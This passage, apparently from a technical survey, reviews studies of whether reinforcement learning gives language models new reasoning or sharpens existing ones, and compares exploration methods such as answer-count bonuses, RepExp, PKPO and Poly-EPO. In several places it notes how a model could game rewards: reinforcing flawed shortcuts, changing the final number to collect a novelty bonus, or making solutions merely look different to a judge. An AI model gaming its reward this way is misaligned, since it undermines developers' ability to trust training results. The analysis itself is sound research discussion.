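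*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. A smaller language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each chain of thought several times. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with the version that the DAPO team trained from it. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024.

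They also prove that a reward for the answer alone can favour correct reasoning, as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. As with checking, rollouts with correct reasoning succeed more often than average, so they tend to get positive advantages. If a flawed shortcut reaches the answer more reliably than sound reasoning on some problem, training will reinforce the shortcut. The proof explains why training improves reasoning that already appears in the rollouts, but it doesn't show that any of that reasoning is new.

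The judge is a possible weakness because it learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's responses and may rate that style more highly. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, and the trained model still scored highly when the judge had to approve the reasoning in every repeated check.

Yue and colleagues had already looked for lucky guesses by reading responses to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On AIME 2024 it had one for five of six, leaving out a doubtful case. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and four of six. The AIME sample is too small to contradict Wen and colleagues. Programming provides stronger evidence, because a program must pass a whole set of tests and can hardly do so by luck. The base models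 caught up with the trained ones in programming too.

Guessing probably explains some of the base model's success on AIME, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The trained model's advantage also depended on the benchmark. Under the stricter measure, the two models performed similarly on easier competition problems, which the base model could solve in a few tries, and the trained model did no better on Minerva.

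### Can training reinforce a path that never appears?

There is also a theoretical argument that training can't take a model outside the base model's support, which is the set of responses the base model gives a nonzero probability. A response with zero probability never appears, so it never earns a reward and never becomes more likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* attributes this argument to Wu and colleagues (2025).

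Taken literally, the argument rules out almost nothing, because the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every possible text is in the support. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually find a correct solution, though not within any realistic number of tries. Some probabilities do become exactly zero when the sampler discards unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues' tests did this, keeping only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. It is more useful to ask whether the base model produces a solution within a practical number of samples.

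The argument also treats each response separately. The same parameters produce every response, so rewarding one can raise the probability of another that the model has never sampled. Training on easier problems may therefore help the model find a solution it could not find at first, if those problems share some of the solution's steps. Qwen3-8B could not build up to Clay and colleagues' film quotation in this way, because no partial version earned a reward, and it never learned the quotation from reinforcement learning alone.

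Building up to a solution in this way would take time, and *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument that most experiments stop too early. It suggests that earlier studies trained on too narrow a range of tasks and ended before real exploration could begin. It reports that a model given prolonged training can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* also reports new reasoning patterns but acknowledges a loss in pass@k.

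With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a reasoning pattern found through self-exploration is new. The base model was trained on so much text that some of it may have contained the pattern.

### A small grammar where every step can be checked

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* avoids this problem with an artificial language of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings. In one version, *q* can become *nd*, *s* can become *iq*, and *a* can become *qs*. A contraction reverses an expansion, so *ndiq* contracts to *qiq*, then to *qs* and finally to *a*. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on random chains of these single steps, so they knew everything in its training data.

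In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to contract a long string to a single target letter. It earned a reward for any properly formatted chain that ended in that letter, even if the steps in between broke the grammar. The model could write at most 256 tokens, which is enough for a solution made of single steps at difficulty 1. At difficulty 2, such a solution is one step too long, and each further level up to difficulty 5 adds another step.

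The harder problems therefore require shortcuts. A macro contraction combines successive steps, for example by turning *qiq* directly into *a*. A parallel contraction carries out separate steps at once, for example by turning *ndiq* into *qs*. The original training data contained neither kind.

| Difficulty | Problems the base model solved in 1,024 tries (of 16) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
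| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 |

After training with GRPO on problems up to difficulty 3, the model could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 tries. The base model solved none of 32 problems at these difficulties in more than 32,000 total attempts, so its average success rate on them was very probably below 1 in 10,000. Even if the base model could produce these solutions, finding them by sampling would have been impractical.

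The new steps appeared slowly. At first, training mainly made the model better at single contractions. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single ones at about 12,500. Parallel contractions increased later still. By the end, the model had already used most of its macro contractions at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of reusable steps rather than finding new ones by chance each time.

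The base model needed practice at several contractions in a row, which reinforcement learning could then compress into one. When its training data contained few contractions, shortcuts never became common. In another version, the researchers raised the share of contractions but seldom let one follow another, and this hardly helped.

This is the clearest evidence that training can build a procedure the base model almost never used. It is weaker evidence about which problems are solvable at all, because the harder levels are hard due to the 256-token limit, and the researchers did not test whether the base model could solve them one step at a time with a higher limit.

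### Why copying the successes worked less well

The same experiment compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its successful rollouts. Both methods used the same prompts and four rollouts per prompt. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then plateaued, while GRPO kept improving and had its largest lead on the hardest problems.

The early result makes sense because training a model to copy its successful attempts is a form of policy gradient, as in STaR. The difference comes from small groups of rollouts.

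Take any feature of a rollout, such as an invalid shortcut. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ successes, let $a$ be the number of successes that contain the feature and $b$ the number of failures that do. The advantages of all the rollouts with the feature add up to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{a}{n}-\frac{b}{G-n}\right)$$

GRPO therefore makes the feature more likely only if it is more common among successes than among failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and the invalid shortcut appears in one success and four failures. The sum is 3.46 × (0.50 − 0.67) ≈ −0.58, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the four failures and trains the model on the whole successful rollout, including the shortcut.

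The models behaved as this calculation suggests. Like GRPO, rejection fine-tuning found valid macro contractions, but it produced many more invalid shortcuts and kept producing them throughout training. It tried many new steps but was worse at separating the useful ones from the rest. In GRPO, failed attempts helped mainly by showing which new steps to drop.

### The same test with a pretrained model

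A model could pass the grammar test by memorising particular strings. To check for this, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a similar task, simplifying circuits of logic gates. They replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens and used supervised training to teach the model what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then used GRPO to reward correct final answers within a limit of 128 tokens. The four harder levels again required the model to combine steps.

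The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved the harder ones, even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the four harder levels in 16 tries. Every step in those solutions passed an exact validity check.

The model applied the combined steps as general rules. For example, $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y)$, where $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", simplifies to $X$ because $Y \oplus Y$ is always false. The model applied this rule correctly in all 20 circuits where it was relevant, with different variables each time. It also simplified $X \lor (Y \oplus Y)$, where $\lor$ means "or", to $X$ in seven of nine cases, although training had never required that rule. But it failed all 11 times on $(X \land Y) \lor X$, where $\land$ means "and", which also simplifies to $X$ but for a different reason.

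The starting model had learned only to remove gates one by one, so these steps were new to it. They may not have been new to Qwen3-4B, which had probably seen the same rules of logic under their usual names. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can build combined steps in a pretrained model, but not how much it drew on knowledge that the supervised training had hidden.

### What 20 released models gained

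Gains like these seem to be rare in practice. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models trained with reinforcement learning, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to their starting models. The starting models could already reason at length, mostly because they had learned from a stronger model. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (answering correctly after finishing) and reach (solving problems that the starting model couldn't).

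Leaving reach aside, pass@1 is the share of responses that finish multiplied by the share of finished responses that are correct. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its responses and gets 70% of those right, so its pass@1 is 42%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 75% of those right, so its pass@1 is 60%. Under Yang's formula, finishing more responses accounts for 0.20 × 0.75 = 15 points of the 18-point gain, and higher reliability accounts for the other 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points.

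Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight and got every one wrong. The subtraction matters because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails eight times in a row 66% of the time.

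With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from finishing more answers within the limit. Much of that gain disappeared when the starting models had a higher token limit. On the problems where training had most increased the share of finished answers at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68%. The starting models scored 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

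Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their starting models seldom hit. At those limits, these 16 models gained an average of 3.2 points in physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The gain from reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets.

Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. With 56 more samples, the starting models solved 87 of the 121 problems that Yang resampled. Most of the rest were chance results or differences in how the answer was written. Only five of the 144 proved to be real gains in physics.

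The trained models also seemed to rely on steps that the starting model could already produce. In a sample of problems that the starting model got right one to four times out of eight, a language model identified 26 steps that decided whether a solution worked. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's responses. In 17 cases, the starting model had written the step in a failed attempt but hadn't followed it through.

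The definition of reach leaves out some possible discoveries. If the starting model never gets a problem right but runs out of tokens even once in its eight tries, the gain counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems made up about a tenth of the gain where the token limit was generous and a third where it was tight. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach above 2 points for only one model, ProRL v2, a successor to the model from the *ProRL* paper, which would reach 6.7 points. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five real gains in physics. This gives some support to long training on varied tasks, although the number of training steps did not predict reach across the models with reported step counts.

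### Looking inside a small model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how training changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Separately trained autoencoders produce different features, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct both before and during reinforcement learning.

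The features that grew stronger mostly responded to layout and notation, such as paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and the symbols around formulas. Most of the improvement in test scores also seemed to come from formatting. The reward required the answer to appear inside a particular marker. After 600 steps, the share of responses that were correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of the marker rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activity, without any reinforcement learning, gave 19.2% when the marker was required and 33.3% when it was not.

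Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy, measured without regard to formatting, from 30.0% to 40.8%. The researchers also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Strengthening these features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added, so the improvement in calculation was harder to reproduce than the change in format.

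In a separate test, the researchers took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. This is good evidence of sharpening on those problems, but the original model could already solve them fairly often, with an average success rate of 23.5% from a single random sample.

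### Why these results can all be true

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as new. In the grammar study, it was a type of step that the base model practically never used. Yang counts a solved problem as reach only if the starting model fails it even with enough room to finish. By that definition, most of the grammar model's success on the harder levels would probably count as finishing, since the base model's usual method doesn't fit within the length limit. The model can have learned a new procedure and still solve only problems that the base model could have solved with a longer response.

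The number of samples matters just as much. The table shows the chance that a base model solves a problem at least once.

| Success rate per try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 10% |

A problem that a model solves in 0.1% of attempts will usually look unsolvable after eight tries, but the model will more likely than not solve it at least once in 1,024. Training that raises the success rate to 50% saves the user about a thousand attempts on average, so calling this "only" sharpening understates its practical value. Du and colleagues' 29 problems are also not evidence about solutions that appear once in 10,000 tries.

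Training length may explain why some studies found only improvements in formatting or reliability. The grammar model needed thousands of iterations before it mainly used shortcuts, and an experiment that ended at iteration 5,000 would have found little except better use of steps the model already knew. But iterations on a small artificial task can't be converted into training steps for a large model, and Yang's results give no reason to expect that longer training alone will expand the range of problems a model can solve.

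The tasks also differ in how much they push the model to find a new method. The grammar and circuit experiments made the familiar method too long, but included easier problems on which the model could still earn rewards. In ordinary mathematics training, the familiar method often still works, so the easiest way for the model to earn more reward is to use it more reliably.

Finally, the starting models differ in how much reasoning they have left to discover. The grammar model had been trained only on single steps. Yang's models had already learned long reasoning from stronger models, so they had less to gain from discovering it themselves. The prompt can also change how well a starting model performs. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, to avoid influencing the reasoning. When Du and colleagues added a few, the original model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to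 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder competition problems, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%.

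## Which changes to training make a model try more varied approaches?

Ordinary GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same reward, whether the group uses one method or eight, so the reward does nothing to counteract the narrowing that training causes. Researchers have tried to change this in two main ways. Some add a bonus for attempts that differ from others, adapting the classical exploration bonus to text. Others score several attempts together, so that each rollout's value depends on what the others contribute.

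### Counting answers instead of texts

Visit counts fail for text because nearly every text is new. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, get round this by counting only the final answers. Mathematics problems have few of these. Even with a large number of samples, their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The bonus for giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is

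$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N$ counts how often the model has given that answer during training. On the ordered-pairs problem, a model that has answered 118 a hundred times would earn a bonus of 0.1 for doing so again, and a bonus of 1 for an answer it has never tried.

Song and colleagues found evidence of the need for such a bonus when they compared reinforcement learning runs with drawing the same number of samples from the base model. Reinforcement learning solved training questions faster at first but solved fewer in the end. It also produced fewer distinct answers than the base model on questions it had not yet solved. GRPO gets no reward signal from those questions, so the loss of variety had spread to them from the solved ones.

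A model could easily get a bonus like this by reasoning as usual and then writing a different number at the end. To prevent this, the method leaves the answer itself out of the update, so that training changes only the reasoning that leads to it. A model could still get the bonus by reaching a new answer through bad reasoning.

With the bonus, models solved more of the training questions, but their test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages models to revisit wrong answers. Repeated tries help a player judge a slot machine because it pays out at random, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. The model still receives a bonus of 0.71 for giving that answer a second time and 0.58 for a third.

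They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive signal until the model has given it four times and a negative one after that. This version improved test results for both models they tried and was the best of the count-based variants in most settings. They switched the bonus off for groups in which every rollout was correct, because by then the correct answer has a high count and the model would be penalised for giving it.

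Varied answers during training don't guarantee a varied model afterwards. A model could collect a history-based bonus by giving the same rare answer in all eight rollouts, then moving to another rare answer next time. Song and colleagues tested a second method that ignores history and penalises answers that repeat within the group. A model could avoid this penalty by giving the same set of eight different wrong answers every time. The second method solved fewer training questions than the history-based version but ended with better pass@k at large $k$. On unsolved questions, it produced an average of 5.39 different answers per group of eight, compared with 4.86 for the history-based version and 4.81 for GRPO. On solved questions, all three produced about 2.3.

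The bigger weakness is that counting answers doesn't show whether a method is new. Two unrelated arguments that both end at 117 count as the same outcome, while different wrong answers to a problem may all come from mistakes in applying the same method. The approach also works only for problems with a short final answer, which a proof doesn't have.

Even in theory, counting answers helps only if training on one response also teaches the learner about other responses with the same answer. Song and colleagues prove that without this condition, in the worst case, a learner loses as much reward as if it had to try the responses one by one. Only when the condition holds does the loss depend on the number of answers, which is much smaller than the number of responses.

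### Novelty in the model's own representations

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepExp, which compares whole responses instead of final answers. RepExp is a simplified, practical relative of the SpannerSampling algorithm.

A language model computes a hidden state at each token, which is a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. RepExp averages the last layer's hidden states over the response to get a rough summary of it. It then subtracts the group's mean and compresses the list with a random projection, to 32 numbers in most training runs. The result is $h$.

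The bonus measures how poorly other responses cover the direction of $h$. Given earlier responses $h_1, \ldots, h_m$, it is

$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j h_j^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The name "elliptical bonus" comes from the shape that this formula traces when its value is held fixed.

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let $\lambda = 1$ and suppose the only earlier response was $(1, 0)$. Then

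$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Another response at $(1, 0)$ earns 1/2, while one at $(0, 1)$ earns 1. A response in between, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, earns 0.36/2 + 0.64 = 0.82. After 100 responses at $(1, 0)$, one more would earn only 1/101. The bonus shrinks with repetition, as a count-based bonus does, but it also gives partial credit to responses that are partly new, which a bonus based on counts of exact texts cannot do.

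During training, $\Sigma$ covers only the rollouts in the current group, including the one being scored. Suppose we skip the subtraction of the mean, and seven of eight rollouts lie at $(1, 0)$ and one at $(0, 1)$. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8, and the other gets 1/2. RepExp multiplies the bonus by a small weight, 0.01 in these experiments, and adds it to the reward for correctness. GRPO then calculates the advantages from the sum.

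With a weight of 0.01, the bonus has a negligible effect in many groups. When two of eight rollouts are correct, it can change an advantage by only about 0.02 under the standard formula. But when all eight are correct, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. In the example, the unusual rollout would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38, the same as if it were the only correct rollout in the group. So the bonus should mainly affect problems that the model already solves every time.

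The same magnification would occur when all eight rollouts fail, so training would reinforce whichever failure looked most unusual. Tuyls and colleagues found that a bonus on such groups hurt performance, so they removed it. Song and colleagues instead kept their bonus when every rollout fails and dropped it when every rollout succeeds.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics datasets. With enough attempts, ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model, while RepExp kept or improved the base model's pass@k. On AIME 2024, RepExp's pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256. An existing method called Unlikeliness, which adjusts the reward to favour responses that are improbable under the current model, did slightly better than RepExp on AIME 2024 up to 64 attempts but worse beyond that.

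This comparison tests only the two bonuses and omits other parts of the Unlikeliness method, including a strong KL penalty. The researchers also used AIME 2024 both to choose which checkpoint to evaluate and to report the results. All methods had this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects their individual scores. On one dataset, each training step took about 37% longer with RepExp because computing hidden states requires an extra pass.

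The base model gave RepExp's responses a lower probability than GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues read this as a sign that RepExp does more than make the base model's likely responses even more likely. But low probability alone doesn't show that the novelty is useful, since a response can be improbable because it uses a rare method or because it is badly written.

Another of their experiments partly separates the two. They sampled thousands of responses per problem from fixed models and used the bonus to decide which ones to check first. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this order was over 50% more efficient on four of five benchmarks, measured by the verifier calls needed to find a correct answer. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states represent the reasoning poorly. The bonus also didn't help when responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.5. Tuyls and colleagues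 suspect that high temperature produces incoherent text, which looks novel but seldom contains the right answer.

### Rewarding at least one success

Instead of defining novelty, a developer can train the model directly on pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The gradient follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \nabla\left[1 - (1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

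Ordinary training follows $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt solves the problem, so training for pass@k just multiplies each problem's update by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes that the factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts fail. A success adds nothing to pass@k if another attempt also succeeds.

With $k = 4$, the weight is about 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. It falls below 1, the weight in ordinary training, once the success rate passes about 37%.

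The weight doesn't depend on which correct method the model used. In the earlier example, the model had a common correct path A with probability 0.6, a rare correct path B with probability 0.1 and a wrong path C. One step of ordinary training lowered B's probability to 0.097. A step of training for pass@4 has the same direction but a weight of only 0.108, so B's probability still falls, though only to 0.0998.

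Pass@k does reward variety when a model can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose two kinds of problem look alike, and method A solves 60% of them while method B solves the other 40%. The best policy for pass@1 always uses A, which gives 60% on both pass@1 and pass@4. The best policy for pass@4 uses A 53% of the time and B 47%, which raises pass@4 to 94% but lowers pass@1 to 51%.

### PKPO

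In practice, the success rate $p$ is unknown, so training has to estimate the gradient from a limited group of rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, introduce PKPO, which does this by considering every possible set of $k$ rollouts in the group, for any $k$ up to the group size. In the version they used for their experiments, a rollout earns credit for each set in which it raises the best score.

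In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers and $k = 4$, there are 70 possible sets of four. Each correct rollout is the only success in 20 of them, so its reward is 20/70 ≈ 0.29. Wrong rollouts get no reward. If only one rollout were correct, it would be the only success in all 35 sets that contain it, and its reward would be 0.5. If six were correct, every set of four would contain at least two successes, so no rollout would get a reward. PKPO also works for graded rewards, such as the share of tests that a program passes, where it optimises max@k, the expected best score among $k$ attempts.

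Walder and Karkhanis compared ordinary training ($k = 1$) with training for $k = 8$, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the percentages on held-out problems.

| Model and task | pass@1, trained with $k=1$ | pass@1, trained with $k=8$ | pass@16, trained with $k=1$ | pass@16, trained with $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
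| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |

The model gained 5 to 11 points with 16 attempts and lost 2 to 4 points with one attempt. PKPO with $k = 2$ beat an ordinary entropy bonus on both measures in all four cases, even though the researchers tried several strengths of the bonus and reported the best result.

The loss in pass@1 can be partly avoided. Training with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k = 1$ produced a model that matched an ordinarily trained one on pass@1 and did better with more attempts.

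On hard tasks, there may be no trade-off. Walder and Karkhanis also used the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract pattern problems that their models could rarely solve. With ordinary training, Gemma2-9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once and reached a pass@1 of 2% on new ones. Training with $k = 8$ raised these figures to 84% and 27%. Llama3.1-8B improved about as much. The researchers think ordinary training stalled because it explored too little.

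*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives another reason why pass@1 can fall. Its toy model solves an easy problem 86% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the two problems pull the shared parameters in nearly opposite directions. Training for pass@10 gives the hard problem a weight of about 3.9 and the easy one a weight of about 0.0000002, so a single training step is determined almost entirely by the hard problem. Pass@10 rises, but average pass@1 falls because the easy problem loses more than the hard one gains.

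PKPO's gradient estimate is also noisier than necessary. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that its credits are never negative, so they don't average to zero within a group as GRPO's advantages do. Their method, MaxPO, subtracts from each rollout's credit a baseline that doesn't depend on that rollout. In the group with two successes, the credits of 0.29 and 0 become +0.21 and −0.07, which add up to zero over the eight rollouts. MaxPO cut the variance of the gradient by 77% on average in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Pass@256, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, improved by 2.4% for that model and by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

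### Pass@k as a change in the KL penalty

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for an ordinary reward multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove that the best policy for pass@k has the same form. Only the weight of the penalty changes, from one value for all prompts to a separate value for each:

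$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*(x))^{k-1}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the success rate of the best policy on prompt $x$. The denominator is the weight from the gradient above. Training for pass@k therefore has the same optimum as ordinary training with a stronger penalty on easy problems and a weaker one on hard problems.

The success rate $p^*$ appears on both sides of the problem, because it depends on the penalty and the penalty depends on it. But it can be found from the base model's success rate $p_{\text{ref}}$ by solving

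$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p^*)}$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.5$ the solutions are:

| Base model's success rate | Best policy for pass@1 | Best policy for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

Pass@4 training raises the success rate on the hardest problem much more than ordinary training does, but barely helps on the easiest. On the problem that starts at a 10% success rate, it ends slightly below ordinary training, because it gives a problem less weight than ordinary training does once the success rate passes 37%.

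Two correct responses to the same prompt have the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Path A stays six times as likely as path B, as in the base model, whether the objective is pass@1 or pass@4. In this idealised setting, pass@k never favours a second method over the first. On easy problems, it changes the model less than pass@1 does, so it keeps more of the base model's behaviour.

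The proof assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, and this sharing causes both the gains from hedging in the example with two kinds of problem and the losses from prompt interference. The equivalence with a different KL penalty is also exact only for right-or-wrong rewards. For graded rewards, Matrenok and colleagues show that ordinary training can match max@k by transforming the reward instead.

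A method called KAPPO uses this result. Before training, it samples a fixed number of responses to each prompt from the base model, estimates the success rate and calculates the adjusted penalty or reward. An existing algorithm then trains the model as usual, with only one new response per prompt if that is all the algorithm needs, whereas PKPO needs at least $k$.

On a validation set of hard competition problems, KAPPO matched PKPO with a fraction of the new rollouts. The preparation added at most 5% to the training time. However, PKPO used groups of exactly $k$ rollouts in this comparison, the smallest size possible, and Walder and Karkhanis had found that its gradient estimates are noisiest at that size. Larger groups might have given PKPO an advantage, but they would have required more rollouts.

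Matrenok and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2026, which took place after the release of both starting models. The gains from ordinary training shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training for a higher $k$ usually improved pass@1 less than ordinary training did, but gave better results with many attempts.

### Rewarding accuracy and variety together

Poly-EPO rewards different methods explicitly. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score a set of $n$ rollouts by multiplying its accuracy by its variety:

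$$f = \left(\frac{\text{correct rollouts}}{n}\right) \times \left(\frac{\text{distinct strategies}}{n}\right)$$

A second language model, the judge, groups all the rollouts for a prompt by strategy, with instructions to ignore differences in tone and phrasing. The method then scores every set of $n$ rollouts for the prompt. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets.

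Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct and use the same strategy, and $n = 4$. The table shows how the advantages depend on the eighth rollout.

| The eighth rollout | Its advantage | Advantage of each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, new strategy | +0.125 | −0.018 |
| Wrong, new strategy | +0.063 | −0.009 |
| Wrong, same strategy | −0.031 | +0.004 |

In the middle row, the wrong rollout becomes more likely and the seven correct ones less likely. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a promising strategy may fail the first few times, and ordinary training would suppress it before the model learned to carry it out. Under pass@k, a failed rollout never gets a positive advantage in their framework. But the score gives a failed strategy that could never work the same credit as a promising one. If all eight rollouts fail, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing,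 as in GRPO.

Poly-EPO multiplies reward by variety, so the correct rollouts in a set raise the value of the variety that a wrong one adds. If novelty is instead rewarded with an added bonus, a wrong rollout needs a large enough bonus to make up for its missing reward, and that gap widens as the model improves. For example, if the bonus is at most 0.5 and the model succeeds more than half the time, a wrong rollout cannot score above average.

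The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per prompt. They compared Poly-EPO with two baselines, GRPO alone and GRPO plus a bonus based on the same judge's groupings. Poly-EPO's pass@k improved more with additional attempts than either baseline's, with gains of up to 20%. The base model outperformed both baselines from about 32 attempts onward. During training, the number of strategies among correct rollouts rose with Poly-EPO, stayed about the same with GRPO plus the bonus, and began to fall after about 200 steps with GRPO alone.

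That count comes from the same judge model that determined the reward, so a model that had learned to make its solutions merely look different to the judge would also score well. Orney and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Two results that don't depend on the judge are more reassuring. Poly-EPO's rollouts diverged earlier in the text than GRPO's, and its most common answer among many attempts was at least as accurate as the other methods', even though its answers varied more.

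Poly-EPO also found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO on tasks with unlimited ways to succeed. In one task, the model had to find numbers $x$ and $y$ that satisfy an equation such as $y = x^2 + 3x + 7$, and each new pair counted as a new strategy. A model could find any number of pairs by repeating the same calculation with different values of $x$, so this result shows variety in the answers more than in the reasoning. The other task, multiplying large numbers by splitting them up, is closer to a test of method, but it relied on a language model to sort the solutions.

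### Temperature and entropy-shaped advantages

Raising the temperature adds randomness whether or not it helps. *TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to test whether the added randomness helps. It samples some of each group's rollouts at a low temperature and the rest at a high one, then calculates the advantages over the whole group. Suppose a group has four rollouts at each temperature, and three succeed at the high temperature but only one at the low temperature. Each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1, so the advantages of the high-temperature rollouts sum to +2. If the results were reversed, they would sum to −2.

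Only the high-temperature rollouts change the model, and the others serve as a comparison. Within a rollout, tokens get more weight where the change in temperature alters the probabilities most. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-32B averaged 70.2% over 16 samples with this method, compared with 68.6% for DAPO and 66.2% for GRPO. A smaller model's pass@16 on a programming benchmark was 62.1%, compared with 57.7% for the best of the other methods. These gains in accuracy don't show whether the models used more ways of solving the problems.

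Training can also use entropy to adjust the advantages directly. *Reasoning with Exploration* raises the advantage of tokens at which the model was uncertain, so a successful rollout reinforces those tokens more than its routine steps. This concentrates learning where methods may diverge, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the alternatives. If the model chose the more likely option at an uncertain point and succeeded, a larger advantage makes that option even more likely. Takashiro and colleagues report that MaxPO did better than a baseline with entropy-shaped advantages.

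### Why there is no standard method

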